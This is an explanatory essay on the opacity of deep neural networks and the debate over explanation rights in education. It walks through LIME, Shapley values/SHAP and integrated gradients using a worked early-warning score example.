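# Explainable AI and the opacity of deep learning: what explanations can and cannot do for educators and regulators

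## What makes a deep neural network opaque?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a given output. This was fairly easy for some early systems. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, used rules that its makers wrote by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Many current systems are deep neural networks, whose rules take the form of millions or billions of numbers that a computer sets from data. Even the engineers who built such a system often cannot tell how or why it reached a particular result, a condition researchers call opacity.

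Schools and universities already use AI systems to make or inform decisions about students. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes tutoring programs that pick the next exercise from a running record of what a student can do, software that scores essays and exams, early-warning systems that identify students likely to fail or drop out, and admissions tools that sift applications. Other software monitors exams and flags suspected cheating. Some of these products use simple statistics and others use deep networks. The consequences of an error also vary, from a few minutes wasted on a badly chosen exercise to a wrong admissions decision that can change a career.

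### From inputs to a prediction

A neural network works only on numbers, so the first step is to turn the input into numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 30,000 in all. A network that sorts cats from dogs maps those 30,000 numbers to a 0 or a 1. For a school, the inputs might be attendance, quiz marks and late assignments. Each item of input is called a feature.

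The network itself consists of small units of arithmetic called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the results, adds one more number, the bias, and puts the total through a simple function, the activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function σ, as in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the neuron's output is

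σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a popular activation function, computes max(0, z), so a negative total becomes zero and a positive one passes through unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with more than one layer between input and output is usually called deep.

Without the activation function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The function's bend at zero lets a network respond to combinations of features, as *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) explains.

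Training sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and a set of examples with known answers, such as past students' records and whether each student passed. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For every weight, the computer then works out how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss, starting at the output layer and going back to the input. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

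new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, η sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The computer repeats this over many small batches of examples. Developers keep some examples back for testing because, as Hanada points out, a network could score perfectly on its training data by memorising it and still fail on anything new.

People choose the data, the arrangement of the layers and the loss function, but not the weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output.

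### Why the weights do not show the reasons

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every weight and repeat every calculation, but this does not reveal the reasons for the network's outputs. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well enough. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

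Deep networks are opaque partly because a single weight means very little. A coefficient in a hand-made formula applies to a named quantity, such as attendance, but most weights in a deep network apply to the outputs of other neurons, which are themselves mixtures of mixtures of the original features. A neuron's position within its layer has no meaning either. Ten neurons in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the network behaves the same in every one if their connections move with them.

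The larger difficulty is that what a network has learned may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three short rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, with the board game Go, where nobody has found a short list and any handful of rules leaves out most of the skill. They suspect that recognising objects is like Go because it depends on so many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to stall at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. The comparison with Go is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that a compact description may yet be found. Researchers have since identified some meaningful patterns inside large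 language models, the networks behind chatbots, but these fall far short of a full account.

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it turns a given input into a given output. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Inference-opacity makes it hard to tell a student why their marks led to a particular score, and training-opacity makes it hard to tell them which earlier students' records made the system the way it is.

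To find the cause of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions), adds one property of deep networks, and checks whether people can still read it. Non-linearity doesn't make the tree unreadable, since if-then rules are already non-linear and people follow them every day. Size does, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions. So he attributes inference-opacity to size. He attributes training-opacity to incremental training, in which the weights shift after every small batch and their final values depend on the order of the batches. Even a network with two weights has that problem, unless the training method guarantees the same result in any order.

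Søgaard admits he cannot prove that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but his argument still helps correct the idea that neural networks are uniquely mysterious. Lipton had similarly argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Often a system is opaque simply because the company that sells it will not reveal how it works. In a 2016 article, *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and a mismatch between the scale of machine-learning mathematics and the scale of human reasoning. Søgaard's inference-opacity belongs to the third. The distinction matters in practice because disclosure alone removes only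 the first source, secrecy.

One source of opacity is secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing, with written warnings, although the court could not verify the method. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that performs barely better than untrained volunteers. A reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner gave access, but trade-secret law stands in the way. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this kind of case shallow opacity, meaning that the person affected does not know the reasons but the institution could find them out if it wished.

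Vendors defend secrecy on two main grounds, trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that vendors can also use these arguments to hide bias or shoddy design, and that regulators should not accept them without scrutiny. They add that people overstate how much technical opacity limits disclosure. Even where nobody can follow a model's calculations, its developer can publish the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates.

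Error rates alone can be very informative. Kieser and colleagues imagine a school testing an early-warning system on 1,000 students. The system correctly predicts the final exam result for 930 of them, or 93 per cent, but it identifies only 30 of the 50 students who fail and wrongly flags 50 who pass. The school could learn all this without understanding the system's weights, and might well decide not to buy it on that basis.

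Disclosure alone does not remove opacity that comes from a lack of skill. Publishing the code helps people who can read it, but everyone else needs teaching or an expert to examine the system for them. Even experts have limited time and memory, so *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats "illiteracy" as too narrow a term for the practical limits people face.

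Disclosure barely reduces the mismatch of scale. A developer who publishes every weight gives the public what the engineers already had, and the engineers could not understand it either. Disclosure partly reduces training-opacity. Nobody can reconstruct how the weights came about without a record of the batches and their order. A computer could use such a record to replay the training, but the record would be far too long for a person to take in.

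*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes further, arguing that machine-learning systems will often be opaque in principle because training sets part of the program without human oversight. That seems too strong. Training can be traced even if nobody oversees it, because every step is arithmetic that a computer can log. But we lack an account of those steps that is short enough for a person to follow.

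### A score with known workings

A small example makes it possible to test such accounts. Suppose a school computes an early-warning score for each student from two features. A is 1 if the student's attendance is low and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 if the student's quiz marks are low and 0 otherwise. The score is

0.10 + 0.20A + 0.30Q + 0.20AQ

and the school flags every student whose score is above 0.50. The last term, AQ, is 1 only when both problems are present.

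| Attendance | Quiz marks | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not low | Not low | 0.10 | No |
| Low | Not low | 0.30 | No |
| Not low | Low | 0.40 | No |
| Low | Low | 0.80 | Yes |

A student with low attendance and low quiz marks gets a score of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80. The school flags the student, though neither problem alone would have been enough for a flag.

The formula stands in for a neural network, and a single ReLU neuron can compute the product AQ exactly. Because A and Q can only be 0 or 1, AQ equals max(0, A + Q − 1), which is the neuron's output with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A real early-warning network would have many more features and weights, and nobody could write its rule in one line. This formula shows exactly how the score is calculated, so anyone can check an explanation of the score against it.

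### What the words mean

The formula is an interpretable model because it is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. Lipton's strict test for this, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The formula passes easily because it has only four terms, but it would fail with forty thousand terms of the same kind.

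An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced an output. It is post hoc when a separate method produces it after an opaque model has been trained. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as this student's 0.80. A global explanation covers the model's overall behavior, including which parts of the model influence its predictions most (*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2018). For the school's score, a global explanation would be that low quiz marks count for more than low attendance and that the two have an additional effect in combination.

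An explanation can also be convincing but unreliable. Suppose a teacher tells the student that low attendance caused the flag. Most people would find this plausible, since students who miss lessons often do struggle. But low attendance alone gives a score of 0.30, which the school does not flag, so the teacher has left out half of what produced the result. The explanation is weak on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He noted that humans already give such explanations, and that crediting admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

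Authors disagree on what interpretability, transparency and explainability mean. Lipton uses interpretability as the umbrella term for transparency, meaning some understanding of a model's mechanism, and post hoc explanation. Kieser and colleagues put explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability under it. They credited this scheme to Lipton, a mistake they corrected in a note added after publication. A decade after Lipton complained that nobody had defined interpretability, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. Laws also use these terms in their own ways. In the EU's AI Act, transparency includes instructions for the organisations that use a system and notices telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

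The most useful sense of transparency for schools is the broad one, which means openness about a system's purpose, data, workings, error rates and use. This covers more than explanation. A school could publish all the test results of an opaque early-warning network, describe its training data and state who acts on the scores, and still be unable to tell a student why their score was 0.80.

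## Does transparency require explanation?

Many writers on AI ethics think that openness of this broad kind is not enough if a student still cannot learn the reasons for a score. Their argument runs:

1. Anyone who makes a consequential decision about a person owes that person reasons.
2. Disclosing a deep network's code or weights does not give those reasons.
3. So a transparent system must also be explainable.

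The conclusion follows only if explaining the network's output is the only way to give the reasons for a decision. Most of the dispute is about this unstated assumption. The argument is strongest where an institution acts directly on the output and nobody has other grounds for the decision. It is much weaker where a person decides on evidence they can state, or where the main worry is whether the system works.

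### The case for explanation

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six sets of AI principles, 47 in all, and found they largely matched the four standard principles of bioethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works?). They argued that the other four depend on it. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand its effects, and they cannot sensibly hand over a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. Holding someone responsible for a bad outcome also requires some understanding of why it happened. They therefore recommended that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reaches socially significant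 decisions.

Only the point about responsibility clearly requires an explanation. A school can learn how a system tends to behave, and what good or harm it does, by testing it and tracking how its students fare.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a fuller account of why people need reasons. The paper starts with a case in Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009 and brought in a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

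Vredenburgh argues that opacity of this kind threatens "informed self-advocacy", which covers being able to have a say in an institution's rules, adjust one's behaviour to them and get mistakes corrected. People need these abilities most in institutions, such as schools, that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid.

Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, took a personality test for each, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest band. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of a red score.

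Vredenburgh makes fairly modest demands of institutions. They must state the rules behind their decisions in general terms, give their reasons for those rules, and tell people what usually leads to the result those people want. They need not trace the calculation behind each decision. A school with an early-warning score would have to tell students that the score is based on attendance and quiz marks, why the school thinks these matter, and what tends to help students in their position pass. Vredenburgh would also have institutions provide experts free of charge, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers, because few people can use an explanation without help.

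For a neural network, the general rules might have to come from a simpler model that imitates it. Vredenburgh accepts that some of these models may be inaccurate, and considers the worry that they could give people an illusion of understanding. The right to explanation would prohibit using an opaque system for a high-stakes decision that allocates harms, or things to which people are entitled, if nobody can find out how to meet the decision's rules. Vredenburgh allows looser explanations for decisions that allocate benefits.

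Kieser and colleagues argue for explanation in education, linking people's autonomy to understanding the decisions that others make about them, especially in exams and university admissions. They also expect students and teachers to lose trust in a system when its decisions look wrong and nobody can say why. Explanations can also help developers find bias, so it might be better to choose a slightly less accurate system whose results are easier to explain. But Kieser and colleagues call explanation essential only for high-stakes uses, and even there they would accept an explanation of just the crucial parts of the process. A program that picks a student's next exercise poses little risk, and they worry that heavy legal duties could discourage schools from using one.

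### What disclosure leaves out

Few critics dispute that a network's weights are not reasons for its outputs. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares explaining a network from its weights to predicting how three bodies move under gravity. Physicists know the equations but have no general solution to them, so a computer has to approximate the bodies' positions step by step.

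With a simpler system, disclosure can be enough. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the program credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and mistakenly sent them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

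Nobody can state a deep network's method so briefly, but its test results may matter more to students than any account of its reasoning.

### Human decisions are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and research has found that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. A judge can tell a defendant how much weight each factor had in the sentence, but nobody can observe how the judge's brain arrived at those weights.

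We accept such reasons because they suit their purpose. If Mary says she is staying in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends do not ask how her brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of explanation from an algorithm, one that shows which factors counted and how much. They object to demands like that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 wanted a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Such a rule could leave people making these decisions by hunch even when an AI system would be more accurate.

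Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation. They object to the kind of explanation that some regulators want, which does not undermine the main argument. They also think the stakes should set the standard, whether a person or an AI makes the decision, though they would probably accept a stricter standard for AI if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human and machine opacity differ in kind. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we have a fair idea of how they go wrong. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Even if a person and a machine give equally good reasons, the machine's hidden processes may contain errors or forms of discrimination that nobody has thought to look for. This seems right, although our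 familiarity with human minds can also mislead us. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

A teacher who tells a student that attendance was the reason for a decision has made a commitment, and can expect complaints for ignoring attendance in the next case. An explanation from a separate program does not bind the network in this way. Machines also break down in ways that a list of factors will not reveal. If a software fault makes an early-warning system read excused absences as truancy, the explanation "low attendance" will look reasonable, and an engineer will need the technical details to find the fault.

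### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London uses cases like this to argue that a good record can justify using an opaque medical system, and Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue similarly about computer simulations. A convincing explanation does not guarantee that a model is right. Sarkar gives the example of astronomers who for centuries predicted the planets' movements accurately with a theory that put the Earth at the centre.

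The full test results for Kieser and colleagues' invented early-warning system show how much a school can learn without any explanation.

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Despite its accuracy of 93 per cent, the system misses 40 per cent of the students who fail, and only 30 of its 80 flags (37.5 per cent) are right. A school that flagged nobody would be right about 950 students, an accuracy of 95 per cent. The system still has some use, since a student it flags is far more likely to fail than the average student, whose risk is 5 per cent. Whether that justifies using it depends on what the school does with the flags. An offer of extra help does little harm to a student who would have passed anyway, while compulsory summer school is a considerable burden.

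A teacher could not learn any of this from the explanation of a single flag. Suppose a completely faithful explanation attributes a student's flag to weak answers to practice problems. The same explanation may be just as faithful for many of the 50 flagged students who went on to pass. A teacher who read all 80 explanations would still not know that most of the flags were wrong, or that the system had missed 20 students who needed help.

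The table's figure of 37.5 per cent is only an average. Kieser and colleagues point out that a teacher deciding whether to send a student to summer school wants to know how certain the prediction is for that student. They want such systems to report the uncertainty of each prediction so that teachers can look more closely at doubtful cases. The table also cannot show that a particular student's marks were entered wrongly, but an explanation might, if it names the mark that influenced the prediction and the student knows it is not theirs.

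Test results also go out of date as students and courses change, which is one reason Zerilli and colleagues want regular performance checks wherever the stakes are high. Some decisions are hard to test at all. An early-warning system's predictions can eventually be checked against exam results, but a university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. It may only be possible to check an essay grade against the opinions of other markers. The reliability argument is therefore much stronger for early-warning systems than for admissions or grading.

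### Who owes the reasons?

The philosopher Scott Robbins has argued that it is a mistake to demand explanations of the tools people use to make decisions, rather than of the decisions themselves. Vredenburgh likewise treats the right to explanation as a claim on decision-makers. If software flags a student and the teacher reads the student's work, talks to the student and then recommends summer school, the teacher can give the student reasons that do not mention the software, even if its neural network remains opaque.

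This works only if the teacher has independent reasons. A teacher with 150 students and an hour to spare may simply pass the flags on. Then, even if the teacher's name is on the decision, the only reason the school can honestly give is that the system flagged the student, and the decision is as opaque as the network's output. The same is true of an admissions office that never reads the applications its software rejects.

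Robbins also argues that people who can judge a model's explanation do not need machine learning, because they must already know which considerations are acceptable and could write the rule themselves. This goes too far, since a school may know that attendance and quiz marks are fair to consider without knowing which combinations of them predict failure. The argument is stronger where a simple rule would do nearly as well as a network.

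### Is explanation the right remedy?

Even if people deserve reasons, a right to an explanation from the system may be a poor way to protect them. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that such a right is probably the wrong remedy for harm done by algorithms, partly because it relies on individuals to find the faults, and they have little time or expertise to do so. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, adds that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

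Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go furthest, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, because an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to get, or a worse way to meet their needs than some alternative. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

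How often a system uses a wrong record or an improper consideration is partly a question of fact, but error rates do not settle it. Most of the 50 mistaken flags in the table could have been reasonable predictions from the available evidence, in which case an explanation would expose no fault. Some faults can also be found without explanations. Discrimination, for example, is often easier to find in statistics covering many people than in one person's case, as Vredenburgh acknowledges. But a student whose record contains an error has no such pattern to use as evidence.

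The free expert advisers Vredenburgh proposes would partly answer the complaint about burdening individuals, since an adviser who sees many cases can notice what no single student could. Vredenburgh also agrees that explanation is useless by itself. Students who learn why they were turned down gain little if they cannot appeal, but a right of appeal also helps little if they cannot tell whether they have grounds to use it. This is a good reason to keep explanation among the remedies, though not to put it ahead of testing and appeals.

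### Houston and England

Two disputes over scores are often cited in this debate, and neither involved a deep neural network. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much better or worse a teacher's students did on tests than a statistical model predicted. The company that calculated the scores kept its software secret, so teachers could not reproduce their results. Their union sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, which might violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

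The Houston case supports the claim that people who make serious decisions owe reasons that others can check. American courts have not always required such reasons. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman notes that the court in the Wisconsin sentencing case did not treat the lack of explanation as a violation of due process.

Houston gives less support to the conclusion that systems must be explainable. The main obstacle was secrecy, and an expert with the code and the data could have recalculated the scores. A short explanation of each score would have helped less, because a teacher who learns that maths results lowered their score still cannot tell whether the records are correct. The scores also depended on one another, so an error in one teacher's data could change another teacher's score.

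In England the authorities cancelled school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school should receive, based largely on its results in earlier years, and the ranking determined which students got which grades. About 39 per cent of A-level grades, which universities use for admission, came out lower than the teachers' estimates. Ofqual published the method with the results. Students protested, and within days the authorities agreed to give them the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's estimate.

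A complete and faithful explanation of a student's grade could have been that the school had rarely produced top grades in the subject and the teachers had ranked four classmates higher. Many students would have found that explanation outrageous, because earlier students' results had limited their own grades. Newman similarly argues that the model favoured rich schools and that understanding how a biased system works does little to make people trust it. Explaining how a system produced a grade is therefore not enough to justify giving it, and people who are owed reasons usually want both an explanation and a justification.

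Explanation still had some value in England, because knowing the method allowed students, journalists and statisticians to say exactly what was wrong with it, whereas the Houston teachers could only say that they had no way to check. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the reversal, since lowering so many grades would have caused anger anyway.

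## How do methods trace a prediction back to its inputs?

A student who asks why an early-warning system gave them a score of 0.80 will usually get a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. The number is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, have more than 100,000 citations, and *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the most common in practice.

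Two methods can give different numbers for the same student even when both work as intended. The school's formula from earlier, 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.30Q + 0.20AQ, shows where the differences come from.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to send in inputs and read the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near one case. The method has four steps:

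1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, LIME deletes random words. For a photograph, it greys out random patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to these results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

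L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the original model, and πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the case x. L is the local error, the sum over all the copies z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in practice is often a fixed limit on the number of features in the explanation.

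The early-warning score has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use each one once. If the student's own record has a weight of 1, a copy with one problem removed has a weight of 1/4, and a copy with both removed has a weight of 1/16, the best-fitting simple model is −0.028 + 0.36A + 0.46Q. It gives this student 0.792, which is nearly right, but it gives a student with neither problem −0.028 when the true score is 0.10. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 0.30 and 0.40. With almost all the weight close to the student, they would approach 0.40 and 0.50. These differences come entirely from σ, which the user sets or leaves at the software's default.

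LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME attributed the program's classification of one message to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the collection that would not hold elsewhere, and this could not be detected from its test accuracy.

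LIME fails when no simple model fits the network's behaviour, even for inputs close to the one being explained. It can also only attribute a prediction to the pieces of the input that it switches on and off. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tone was the reason. LIME also usually alters copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different attributions. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026), in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, consider this a problem when a student disputes a grade.

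### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Researchers later applied it to predictions, treating the features as the people and the model's output as the proceeds.

Suppose the model starts with a stand-in value for every feature, and these are replaced with the student's real values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when its real value replaces the stand-in, averaged over all possible orders of replacement. If the stand-ins are good attendance and good quiz marks, the score starts at 0.10 and there are two possible orders.

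| Order | Change from attendance | Change from quiz marks |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance first | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Quiz marks first | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The extra 0.20 for having both problems goes to whichever feature is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. The two Shapley values add up to 0.70, the difference between this student's 0.80 and the starting 0.10.

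For d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values, so the last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

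Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the contributions add up to the whole difference being explained.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same credit.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two.

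The school's formula shows why these properties allow only one way to divide the credit. By additivity, each term can be shared out separately. The term 0.20A depends only on attendance, so attendance gets all of it, and quiz marks get all of 0.30Q for the same reason. In 0.20AQ, neither feature has an effect without the other, so by symmetry each gets 0.10. The totals are again 0.30 for attendance and 0.40 for quiz marks. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, works in much the same way, by breaking any set of outputs down into terms of this kind.

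SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known version for machine learning. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. Within that group, only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's credit when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. The paper also gave weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values. With these weights, the simple model must match the original model's output exactly when all the features are present and when none are, so it could not output −0.028 for a student with neither problem.

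Computing the values directly takes a very large number of calculations, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Two features have four combinations, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of the combinations or orders. When orders are sampled at random, halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

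*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent, but that the problem is #P-hard for networks with a common S-shaped activation function. Computer scientists do not expect to find a fast exact method for #P-hard problems. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the hardness results to ReLU networks, even when each missing feature is replaced by a single fixed value.

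### Removing a feature

A network needs a value for every input, so removing attendance means replacing it with another value. The formula for Shapley values does not specify which value to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless, because different replacements give very different results and each set of results consists of Shapley values.

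The simplest choice is a baseline, one reference case that supplies all the stand-in values. The calculation above used a student with good attendance and good quiz marks. Suppose the school instead uses one with low attendance and good quiz marks, whose score is 0.30. Switching attendance to the real student's value changes nothing, since both students have low attendance. Switching the quiz marks raises the score from 0.30 to 0.80, so the Shapley values are now 0 for attendance and 0.50 for quiz marks.

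Another option is to average over many reference cases. If half of them were students with neither problem and half were students with only low attendance, the values would be 0.15 and 0.45, halfway between the two results. However, an average can hide large attributions that differ between comparisons. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a prediction of how many bicycles people would rent in a certain hour. The time of day had a tiny average attribution, yet it had the largest attribution in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others, so these effects cancelled out in the average.

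Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference cases to fit the question. For example, a student whose essay got a B+ from grading software probably wants to know what kept it from an A−, so the explanation should compare it with essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays. They applied the same idea to a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. When they compared a rejected applicant with all applicants, the applicant's income, credit score and debts all had attributions of about zero. When they compared the same applicant only with accepted applicants, each of these counted against the applicant, though the number of recently opened accounts still mattered most.

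Vendors can also abuse the freedom to choose a baseline. A feature with the same value in the case and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so a vendor who compared each female applicant only with other women could report that sex contributed nothing, even if the model relied on it heavily. A school or regulator that receives an attribution without its baseline cannot tell whether this has happened.

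### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to a network's weights can use calculus instead of altered copies of the input. The gradient measures how fast the output score would change if a given input changed slightly. Training already calculates gradients for the weights, and the same backward pass can supply them for the inputs, so they take very little computation.

The early-warning score has a slope of 0.20 + 0.20Q for attendance (A) and 0.30 + 0.20A for quiz marks (Q). For this student, A and Q are both 1, so the slopes are 0.40 and 0.50.

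Slopes can mislead when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

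IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline, x′, to 1 at the actual input, x. In practice, a computer averages the slopes at 20 to 300 steps along the line between them. Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

A and Q both equal α along the line from a baseline with neither problem. The slope for attendance is 0.20 + 0.20α, which averages 0.30, and the slope for quiz marks averages 0.40. These averages match the Shapley values, but the calculation uses students who cannot exist in the school's records, such as one whose attendance is half low.

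Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have been raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The straight line is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes another path.

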